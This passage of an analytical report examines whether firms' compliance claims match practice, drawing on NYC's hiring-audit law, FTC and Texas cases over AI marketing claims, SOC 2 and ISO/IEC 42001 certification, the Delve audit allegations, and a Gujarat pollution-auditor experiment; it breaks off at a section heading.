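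The Comptroller's review is better evidence about firms, because it examined employers that had acknowledged the law by publishing something. If many of the 17 potential problems are real, a posted audit is weak evidence that an employer has met even the law's own requirements. But the problems would not necessarily indicate symbolic adoption, because some of these employers may have misunderstood vague rules or trusted a poor auditor.

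The case also complicates Edelman's account of vague laws. In that account, employers created visible procedures partly because a court might count them in the employer's favour. Under Local Law 144, the audit results can contain evidence against the employer, and the vague part of the law lets employers avoid producing them, so employers have reason to create less paperwork. The law specified the test in some detail, but that did not ensure public results because employers could decide that the test did not apply to them.

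The evidence about small vendors is indirect, because the law does not regulate them and the studies counted employers and audits without measuring how vendors behave. The law can still affect the CV-screening vendor if a customer in New York asks for an audit before signing a contract. Another customer might decide that its use of the tool falls outside the law and never ask, so the vendor's own testing could depend on how its customers' lawyers interpret the law's definitions.

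Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. That would save researchers hundreds of hours and stop old reports from disappearing. It would not by itself end null compliance, because an employer missing from the collection might simply have no covered tool. The city would also have to require employers that use hiring software to declare whether they consider it covered, and why. Investigators could then check whether the stated reasons were true.

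## Do AI vendors do what their public claims say?

Vendors publish claims about their products voluntarily, because the claims help sell them, whereas employers in New York could avoid publishing an audit by deciding that the law did not cover their tool. US consumer protection authorities can demand a vendor's internal documents and compare its claims with what it did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices, has been the most active of these authorities on AI. The vendors in the cases below settled, so no judge decided whether the allegations against them were true.

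### Capability and governance

Vendors make capability claims about what a product can do and governance claims about how they keep it under control, such as by testing it for bias, measuring its accuracy, having people review its output, or using personal data only with consent. A customer can check a capability claim by trying the product. But trying a CV-screening tool would not show whether its vendor tests every release for bias, because an untested tool can still be fair.

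In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies, which makes security scanners used in schools, of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The scanners had missed weapons in several schools, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Evolv's settlement with the FTC let some schools cancel their contracts.

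The case against accessiBe was similar, although its customers were buying help with compliance. The company claimed its plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making websites usable by disabled people. The FTC alleged that it could not, and accessiBe paid $1 million. The FTC also accused the company of presenting articles and reviews as independent when it had undisclosed links to the reviewers.

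### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian company, sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, who built it into products such as a home security system that residents access by scanning their faces. Until early 2024 its website promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". IntelliVision was making one claim about the software's bias and another about how it trained the software.

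The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that public test results contradicted the company's claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition and publishes the results. The error rates differed by people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also told potential customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in December 2023 at least 100 algorithms did better on one of the institute's measures, how often software fails to match two images of the same person.

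The FTC alleged that the second part was also false because IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images. The institute's tests could not have revealed this. The figure presumably came from IntelliVision, since outsiders could not have counted the faces.

The complaint did not define bias. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explained why the FTC could bring the case anyway. Ferguson, who later became the agency's chair, thought that unequal error rates were only one possible meaning of bias, and that others might depend on the developers' intentions or diligence. But IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, so it needed evidence that its claim was true under every meaning a reasonable customer might understand, including equal error rates.

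The same reasoning would create a problem for the CV-screening vendor. Its test showed women passing at 91% of the rate for men, but women got interviews at only 73% of the men's rate. If the vendor advertises "no gender bias", a customer could reasonably think that women and men are equally likely to get an interview. The vendor would be safer publishing the 91% figure and explaining how it was measured, although a customer might still miss the difference between passing the test and getting an interview.

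The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its facial recognition is accurate, effective or free of bias unless competent and reliable testing supports the claim. The announced terms did not require the company to pay anything or admit wrongdoing. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said each later violation could cost up to $51,744 under the rules then in force.

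IntelliVision may not count as a small firm under the European Union's definition, which takes into account the staff of a controlling company. Its parent company, Nice North America, sold products containing IntelliVision's software.

### An accuracy figure from someone else's test

A vendor that advertises an accuracy rate implies that someone has measured it on the kind of material its customers will use. Workado, an Arizona company, sold mainly marketers, students and other writers a tool for detecting AI-written text. It claimed 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

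According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado neither built nor trained the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The FTC said Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' test on academic text, and never tested the tool on marketing copy or on text from the other AI systems Workado claimed it covered.

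The students had also published results for non-academic text. The model classified 74.5% of a mixture of human and AI writing correctly in their best result, but recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC therefore concluded that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" for someone checking AI-written copy.

The comparison to a coin toss holds only for AI-written text. If the 53% for AI text and the 74.5% overall come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model must have classified about 96% of the human writing correctly, since 96% and 53% average about 74.5%. It would then mislabel about 4% of human writing as AI, compared with half for a coin toss. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called the 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, which confuses the share of AI text detected with the share of all text classified correctly.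 Workado's claim was far too high on either measure.

The 98.3% was a real test result, but for a use that most of Workado's customers did not have. The CV-screening vendor's test does not match its customers' use either, but that vendor is following its own written rule. The FTC did not allege that Workado had any rule about testing. A false public claim therefore does not prove a gap between policy and practice, because a firm with no policy can also make one, for example when someone writing an advertisement copies a number from a website.

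The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025, again without announcing an admission by the company. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. It must also report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. These duties create records that the FTC can later inspect, which a ban on false claims alone would not do.

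### A rate almost too low to measure

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. AI systems that write text sometimes produce false or misleading statements, called hallucinations. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

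Texas announced its settlement with Pieces in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state found the rate Pieces claimed "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company "may have violated" consumer protection law. The FTC used stronger language against IntelliVision and Workado. Pieces denied any violation in the settlement and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

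If Pieces meant fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, it would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident of its claim. If a clinician needs two minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the review would take 10,000 hours, or nearly six years of one person's work. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a review, but few small firms could afford one. The company may have counted errors per sentence or used software to look for them. A customer would need to know how it counted and checked for errors before relying on the figure.

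Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such figures, it must explain clearly what they mean or, according to Kelley Drye, have a third party substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas can end it after one year if asked. The case is better evidence of an unclear claim than of a false one, because Pieces disputes the allegation and the state called the rate only "likely" inaccurate.

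### Consent for data that nobody collected

The clearest recent case about a governance claim involves MindSift, a New Hampshire marketing firm. In 2023 it began selling Active Listening, a service that supposedly used AI to detect useful conversations near people's phones and other smart devices so that local businesses could advertise to the speakers. MindSift worked with 1010 Digital Works, a firm with a single owner, and also sold the service through Cox Media Group, a much larger company.

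According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift assured customers that its data came only from people who had "explicitly opted in". It also wrote replies for Cox to send to sceptical customers, including one stating that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour data it used. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that MindSift bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. It also alleged that only a fraction of the people on those lists lived near the business paying to reach them.

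The FTC alleged that the claim about consent was also false. MindSift based that claim on people accepting terms of service when they install an app. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not consent to the use of recordings from inside someone's home, and that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

The FTC charged MindSift with deceiving its own customers and, separately, with giving Cox the means to deceive others. A small vendor that gives a false answer about bias testing in a reseller's questionnaire could face the same two charges.

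The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works each pay $25,000, and Cox pays $880,000. None of them admitted wrongdoing, according to marketing agency Relevant Audience's article *FTC locks Cox Media Group's fake Active Listening ad product*.

### Orders that vendors can obey by claiming less

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to order MindSift and 1010 Digital Works to set up governance programmes and obtain people's consent. The FTC (2026) declined in a letter, because the two firms had not actually listened in on anyone. It had designed its orders to stop the false statements it alleged. The orders also impose reporting and record-keeping duties, some lasting 20 years.

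That reasoning makes sense for MindSift, but orders in deception cases generally let a vendor choose whether to change what it does or what it claims. IntelliVision can comply with its order by testing for bias or by deleting the word "bias" from its website, and deleting the word costs less. Workado can likewise stop advertising an accuracy rate. Customers are better off without a false claim, but the product may be no fairer or more accurate than before.

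Authorities can regulate practice directly when they allege that the practice itself was unlawful. The FTC had earlier banned Rite Aid, an American retailer, for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after alleging that it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. Rite Aid was a large deployer rather than a small vendor, but the case shows that the FTC can restrict how a company uses AI as well as how it advertises.

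The FTC can also withdraw its orders. In December 2024, it banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. A year later, after the White House told the FTC to review orders that burden AI innovation, the agency withdrew the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the original complaint never alleged that Rytr itself had created deceptive material or knew that customers were using its reviews to deceive. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described the withdrawal as the first result of the review.

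The withdrawal does not undermine the other cases. In the same document, the FTC said it would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do. The FTC's case pages, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* and *Workado, LLC*, show no change to either order. The charge that MindSift gave Cox the means to deceive also fits the FTC's reasoning in Rytr, because MindSift wrote the misleading material itself.

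### Which false claims come to light

The FTC's complaints against IntelliVision, Workado and MindSift do not state what prompted the investigations. Publicity is one likely prompt in the Active Listening case. Gizmodo's *FTC Fines Marketers Nearly $1 Million for Not Actually Listening* reports that Cox's website made headlines in 2023 by announcing that people's devices were listening to them. For IntelliVision and Workado, much of the evidence was already online. A customer could have looked up IntelliVision's test results, but would have needed to know which model Workado used to find its results.

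Some claims are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision's software has no bias | Error rates for different groups | Anyone, from published tests |
| IntelliVision trained it on millions of faces | Training records | The vendor |
| Workado's detector is 98% accurate | A test on marketing text | Anyone who runs one |
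| Pieces makes fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | A very large review of summaries and patients' records | The vendor and its hospitals |
| MindSift's data comes from people who opted in | Records of consent and of data purchases | The vendor and its suppliers |
| The CV-screening vendor tests every release | Dated test records | The vendor |

Claims about a vendor's internal work are usually the hardest to check. If authorities rarely bring cases about them, one reason may be that outsiders have no grounds to complain. An employer can discover that a CV tool rejects too many women, but not that the vendor skipped 22 bias tests. A vendor employee who knows could report it, or an authority could demand the records while investigating something else. The small number of governance cases is therefore weak evidence that governance claims are usually true.

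The number of cases also depends on what an authority chooses to pursue, so it doesn't measure how many vendors made false claims. DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases about deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. In some recent cases, AI was mainly part of a sales pitch for making money. Air AI, for example, settled allegations that it had misled small businesses about earnings and refunds. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, according to CFO Dive.

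The FTC's priorities have also shifted. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over the capabilities of AI products. DiResta (2026), in the law-firm briefing *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, is more specific, saying that the agency has retreated from treating a tool as unlawful because someone might misuse it but still pursues false statements about what a tool does. In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy on companies that steer an AI system's answers towards undisclosed aims. Any future drop in cases about bias claims could therefore reflect the new priorities rather than fewer false claims by vendors.

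To estimate how often vendors' claims are false, researchers would have to choose the vendors before knowing which ones had done something wrong. For example, they could take every company that submitted a facial recognition algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in a given year and compare its claims about accuracy and bias with the published results. The resulting rate would apply only to vendors willing to have their products tested. To check a claim such as "we test every release", researchers would need a random sample of vendors and access to their dated test records.

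## What does a compliance certificate prove about a vendor?

A customer would need dated records that only the vendor holds to find out whether the CV-screening vendor tests every release. A compliance certificate is supposed to solve this problem. An outside auditor looks at the records, and the customer relies on the auditor's conclusion instead of the vendor's word.

A small AI vendor may hold two kinds of certificate. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report covers how a service company protects its customers' data, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI.

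### How a vendor gets a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2. Every report must cover security, and a vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm that does the examination. Software can help collect the evidence, but only a certified public accountant can issue the report (Wisnieski, 2026, *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation*).

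The criteria are general, so the vendor writes its own list of controls, the specific things it does to meet the criteria. For a criterion about access to data, the control might be that the office manager closes a departing employee's accounts within a day. The vendor also describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor, an independent accountant, then decides how to test the controls, examines the evidence and signs an opinion on the vendor's claims about them. Accountants call this an attestation.

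A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers their operating effectiveness, meaning whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor tests this by sampling. If 12 people left the company during the period, the auditor might check when the office manager closed the accounts of five of them.

Suppose the CV-screening vendor lists its bias test as a control, which SOC 2 does not require. On 31 January, an auditor preparing a Type I report would find a sensible rule, a named owner and results on file. The vendor could still be showing customers that report in December, after 22 untested releases. An auditor preparing a Type II report on the whole year would almost certainly notice the missing tests. Only four of the 26 releases were tested, so any sample of five would include at least one untested release.

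Sampling is less reliable when a vendor breaks its rule only occasionally. If the vendor had skipped three of the 26 tests, a random sample of five releases would miss all three about half the time. An auditor who finds a skipped test lists it as an exception and judges whether it is serious enough to change the overall opinion. A report can therefore contain both a favourable opinion and a list of failures, and a customer who reads only the opening pages will not see the list.

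### How a vendor gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO, the international standards organisation, helps write the standard but does not certify anyone. The vendor hires a certification body to do that. National accreditation bodies supervise many certification bodies, but a vendor can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited one.

An accredited audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the vendor's documents to see whether it is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff work as the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

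The standard requires a firm to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. The firm must also write a statement of applicability, which goes through a list of possible controls and justifies using or omitting each one. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio.

| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Accounting firm that the vendor pays | Accounting firm that the vendor pays | Certification body that the vendor pays |
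| Subject | Design of controls on one date | Design of controls, and whether they worked over months | The firm's system for managing AI |
| What the customer usually receives | Description, list of controls, opinion | The same, with each test and its result | A short certificate stating what part of the firm it covers |
| Evidence about how the model behaves | None | None, unless a listed control concerns it | Indirect: the firm has a process for assessing effects |

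A genuine Type II report that includes the bias test among its controls would be good evidence that the vendor has no policy-practice gap on that rule, but poor evidence about a means-ends gap. If the vendor had tested all 26 releases at the wrong cut-off, it would still pass, because its staff did what the rule required. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask whether the cut-off made sense, since the standard covers effects on people, but could also accept the vendor's reasoning without running a new test.

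Most SOC 2 reports will not mention the bias test. An employer that asks the CV-screening vendor about fairness and receives a clean SOC 2 report learns something about passwords, backups and access to applicants' data, but not whether the tool marks women down.

### The accusations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that nobody had done it for hundreds of companies. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of an employee at a former customer of Delve, an American start-up that sold compliance software. People at other customers helped with the analysis. Delve reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

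The previous December, someone emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public. The email also called the reports fraudulent. Delve's chief executive replied that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, that the other claims were false, and that every customer's report was still valid.

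The 575 files that DeepDelver obtained from the leak were 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, a security standard. One sentence, about security software that scans devices, appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. This doesn't show that the reports were identical, since many honest reports could share a sentence about a common control.

Other findings are harder to explain by shared wording. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the customers had filled in the description of their company. In two drafts, the company details were random letters such as "sdf", apparently typed to try out the system. One draft had one accounting firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

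All 259 Type II reports contained the same test results. In each, the auditor could not test four controls because the events that trigger them had not happened: there had been no security or cyber incidents, no significant changes among key staff, and no customers who left. The wording about security incidents was missing the same verb in every report.

DeepDelver also accused Delve of supplying evidence of work that nobody had done. Customers could accept ready-made board minutes, a list of ten standard risks as their risk assessment, and three invented incidents as their security exercise. DeepDelver's employer had forgotten to enrol some staff before the audit period began, and DeepDelver said Delve still marked their training, background checks and device security as complete.

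### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, denied faking anything. Delve wrote that it does not issue audit reports. It said that it gives auditors a dashboard of evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that customers could use an auditor from its network or choose their own. Delve attributed the similar wording to standard sets of controls, and said that the board minutes were templates which customers were responsible for correcting.

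That explains the similar lists of controls reasonably well. Small software companies face much the same security problems and often run on the same cloud services, so writing a new list for each one would be wasteful. The same explanation works less well for the test results, because a result is supposed to depend on what the auditor found at that company.

The four untested controls show the difficulty. If each company independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period its report covered, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about 7%. If each company's chance were 95%, it would be about two in a million. So it is very unlikely that the statement was true of all of them.

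But the leaked files were drafts, and a false placeholder in a draft deceives nobody if the auditor corrects it before signing. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions that customers had published, and reported that in one case the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. These few comparisons cannot establish what happened to several hundred reports, but the auditors' working papers could, since they should show what each auditor looked at and when.

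DeepDelver is anonymous and angry with Delve, and sometimes speculates about people's motives. The counts are more reliable than the speculation because DeepDelver published the leaked files, and anyone can search them for the same sentences.

The Tech reported that in a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Infinity Compliance (2026) reports that Delve's investigation found signs that someone had posed as a customer. How the files got out could affect how far to trust DeepDelver's selection of screenshots, but it does not affect whether the auditors tested anything.

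The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, removed Delve from its directory. Delve's chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers free repeat audits from a new group of auditors. The offer is a sensible way to reassure customers and does not amount to admitting that the earlier audits were false.

Delve has also been drawn into a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to help train AI models. The breach came through LiteLLM, software made by BerriAI. According to a Business Insider report reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one complaint names BerriAI and Delve as defendants alongside Mercor, describes Delve as having certified BerriAI's compliance, and cites the whistleblower. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five lawsuits Mercor data breach litigation breakdown* (2026) describes another suit, which targets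 Mercor alone. The complaint against Delve repeats DeepDelver's accusations but does not prove them. The plaintiffs would presumably also have to show that a proper audit would have made the breach less likely, which is difficult because companies with sound audits have breaches too.

### What one customer did with its certificate

DeepDelver's description of their own employer is useful whatever the truth about the auditors, because it shows a small firm adopting ready-made policies from Delve that it knew were inaccurate. Correcting them would have taken about a week, and the firm decided it could not spare the time. As soon as it joined Delve, it could also publish a web page listing its security measures, including data recovery exercises it had never carried out.

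The firm used Delve's software to answer about 70% of the questions in customers' questionnaires. The software drew its answers from the policies, so the firm falsely told customers that it regularly practised restoring its backups and that experts had spent 200 hours trying to break into its systems. DeepDelver wrote that the firm kept quiet about this.

Many large customers accepted the SOC 2 report without looking at it. Others asked for more, such as the penetration test results, and the firm then rushed to do the missing work outside Delve's software, too late to save some of the contracts. This is consistent with a vendor's practice depending on the evidence its customers ask for. The account comes from a single anonymous author who has reason to blame Delve, but who had little to gain by inventing the parts that embarrass their own firm.

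However, a doubtful certificate does not show that a particular vendor is careless. Scape, another Delve customer, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, but outsiders no longer have an independent reason to believe it and must again rely on the vendor's word. IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also face legal liability, even though they may have known less about the audits than Delve did.

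A reporter for Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve* contacted the 11 customers that DeepDelver had named. Of the handful that replied, none defended Delve.

### Why one report would not have been enough

Each of the suspicious statements looks ordinary in a single report, so the pattern appears only when someone compares many reports. A start-up can easily go three months without losing a customer or having a security incident, and a reader would take the missing verb for a typing error.

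Hardly anyone can compare SOC 2 reports from different companies, because the reports describe a company's defences and are shared in confidence. The CV-screening vendor and its customers can see that vendor's report. The accounting firm and the compliance platform can see hundreds, but they are the ones under suspicion. In the Delve case, an outsider could compare the reports only after a leak.

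The leak was only part of the explanation. DeepDelver and colleagues at other companies had already found the process suspiciously easy. They compared their experiences after receiving the December email, and learned from those conversations what to look for in the files.

Large customers could make a similar comparison without a leak. A bank that buys software from 400 vendors may hold SOC 2 reports from most of them. If 12 of those reports come from the same small accounting firm, an employee could compare them in an afternoon. The useful parts to compare are those that should differ between companies, such as the number of new employees the auditor checked, the exceptions, and the events reported as not having occurred, because the standard descriptions of controls will look alike even in honest reports.

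A careful reader can sometimes find a problem in a single report, without comparing it to other companies' reports. DeepDelver describes a company that replaced Delve's standard description with its own and claimed that the audit covered all five of the AICPA's categories, though the tests covered only security. A reader would have to read past the opinion to notice this.

### What the AICPA told its reviewers

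The AICPA was worried about quick audits before DeepDelver published anything. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned that accountants could compromise their independence by agreeing to unrealistic deadlines or by taking referrals from a platform that promises its customers a good result. In April, the journal's *SOC engagements* discussed accountants who have business arrangements with compliance software makers and also examine those makers' customers.

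Such arrangements make the usual conflict of interest worse. An accountant who finds clients individually risks losing one client by writing a critical report. If a platform sends an accounting firm 250 of its 300 clients, the firm could lose most of its business over a few critical reports. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarises the AICPA's position that a report has value only if the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions stay independent of the commercial relationship. Plante Moran is an accounting firm that sells these examinations, so it benefits when customers distrust cheaper ones.

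Accounting firms that do this work must have another accountant review it from time to time, a process called peer review. The reviewer examines the firm's working papers as well as its finished reports. According to the AICPA, the review must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. The reviewer can therefore see the evidence that was missing from the public argument about Delve.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new advice that the AICPA gave reviewers in May 2026. The article does not mention Delve. It warns that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the current problems. Reviewers should find out which platforms a firm uses, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see warning signs, they may need to choose several examinations, often about five, led by different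 partners, and compare the reports with one another and with earlier years' reports, looking for identical risk assessments, controls, sample sizes or tests.

If a firm copied nine in ten of its reports, a random sample of five would almost always include at least two copies. If it copied three in ten, the chance of finding at least two would be a little under half. Five reports are therefore enough to catch a firm that copies nearly everything, but not enough to reliably catch a firm that copies only for its least demanding clients.

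The time spent on an audit is another clue. The contents list for the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), the bulletin that carried the advice, includes an item on hours as a risk factor in SOC 2 work. DeepDelver reports that a person connected to two of the audit firms offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 in total. At $100 an hour, that would pay for under 20 hours of work on both, including the writing.

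When a reviewer concludes that a firm's SOC 2 work does not meet professional standards, the firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider check its completed examinations. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers early in each review of a firm that does SOC 2 work, to help them choose which examinations to look at.

An earlier edition of the advice, AICPA's *Reviewer alert* (2025), carries a notice that the Peer Review Board has not approved its contents, so they are not formal guidance. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the original conflict of interest recurs in the review. The AICPA partly addresses this by having specialists recheck some reviewers' work.

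### From security reports to AI governance certificates

The leaked files were about security and included no AI governance certificates. The only direct link to AI governance is that Delve's sales listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace also offered help with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework for AI risk. This shows that the same companies sell security and AI compliance services to the same start-ups, but it is not evidence that any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is false.

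The incentives do carry over. The vendor chooses and pays the certification body, wants the certificate quickly to win a contract, and can fill in its documentation from templates. In industries with far more data than AI governance, researchers have tested what happens when auditors depend on the companies they inspect.

The means of detection carry over less well. The AICPA's peer reviewers supervise accounting firms, so their new instructions do not apply to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Comparing certificates would also reveal nothing, because they are short and are supposed to look alike. Somebody would have to compare the risk assessments, statements of applicability and auditors' notes, which customers rarely receive. An accreditation body could do this, because it can ask a certification body for its files.

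Copied documents should be easier to recognise in AI governance than in security, where two software companies can reasonably have the same password rule. A company that scores job applicants and one that predicts crop yields affect different people in different ways, so if their harm assessments match, at least one assessment was probably not written with the company's own product in mind.

Comparing the wording will become less useful, though, because a language model can now describe the same imaginary test in 494 different ways. Specific facts are harder to fake. If an auditor's file for the CV-screening vendor names the five releases the auditor checked and the date of each test, a reviewer can look for the matching entries in the vendor's own system. Anyone who invented a test would also have to fake an entry there, with a plausible date, for a release that really existed.

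## What has exposed auditors who report compliance that is not there?

A reviewer who compares an auditor's file with the client's records can catch an auditor who reported a test that nobody ran. The comparison fails if the auditor invents a result and the client confirms it. A back-check, a second, independent measurement of the same thing, can expose the invented result. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where economists back-checked pollution auditors and also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

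### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose an audit firm, agreed a price with the firm and paid it. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

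*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report and close a factory that submitted no report.

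Audit prices were so low that some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. Because it did not follow up on the audits, factory owners went to court to abolish them, but failed.

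### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories, most of them textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new audit system for two years, while the rest kept the usual one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom the factory had to accept. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.

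In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged these differences, giving equal weight to air and water. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Since errors in opposite directions could cancel out, the score penalised consistent understatement more than carelessness.

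Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the usual system. They did not warn those factories' auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 73% of factories were at 75% to 100% of that limit and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

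Economists use the term "bunching" for such a cluster of values on the acceptable side of a limit. It is a warning sign but does not prove that anyone lied. Factories might spend just enough on filters to meet the limit, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. But the back-checks did not cluster there, as they would have in either case.

The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a proper reading. Some auditors may have had a standard answer that they gave even when the truth would have pleased the client more. The identical test results in the leaked Delve drafts would fit the same habit if the auditors signed the drafts unchanged.

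The pattern held across eight air and water pollutants. The shares below are approximate because they come from the study's statistical estimates.

| System | Reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Within the limit | 85% | 56% |
| Usual | Just under the limit | 37% | 10% |
| New | Within the limit | 67% | 62% |
| New | Just under the limit | 18% | 9% |

Auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points under the usual system and by about five points under the new one, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the last row shows.

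Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more violations when the researchers assigned them to a factory than when the factory hired them, so the new system did not just attract more honest auditors.

### Did the factories become cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged for new measurements at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance.

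The dirtiest factories had made most of the reductions, probably because of how the regulator responded to pollution. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's electricity made up fewer than 10% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% when they found more than ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much more dangerous to a very dirty factory than to one slightly over the limit.

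The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the usual system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real because those factories had a history of violations.

### Which change made the auditors more honest?

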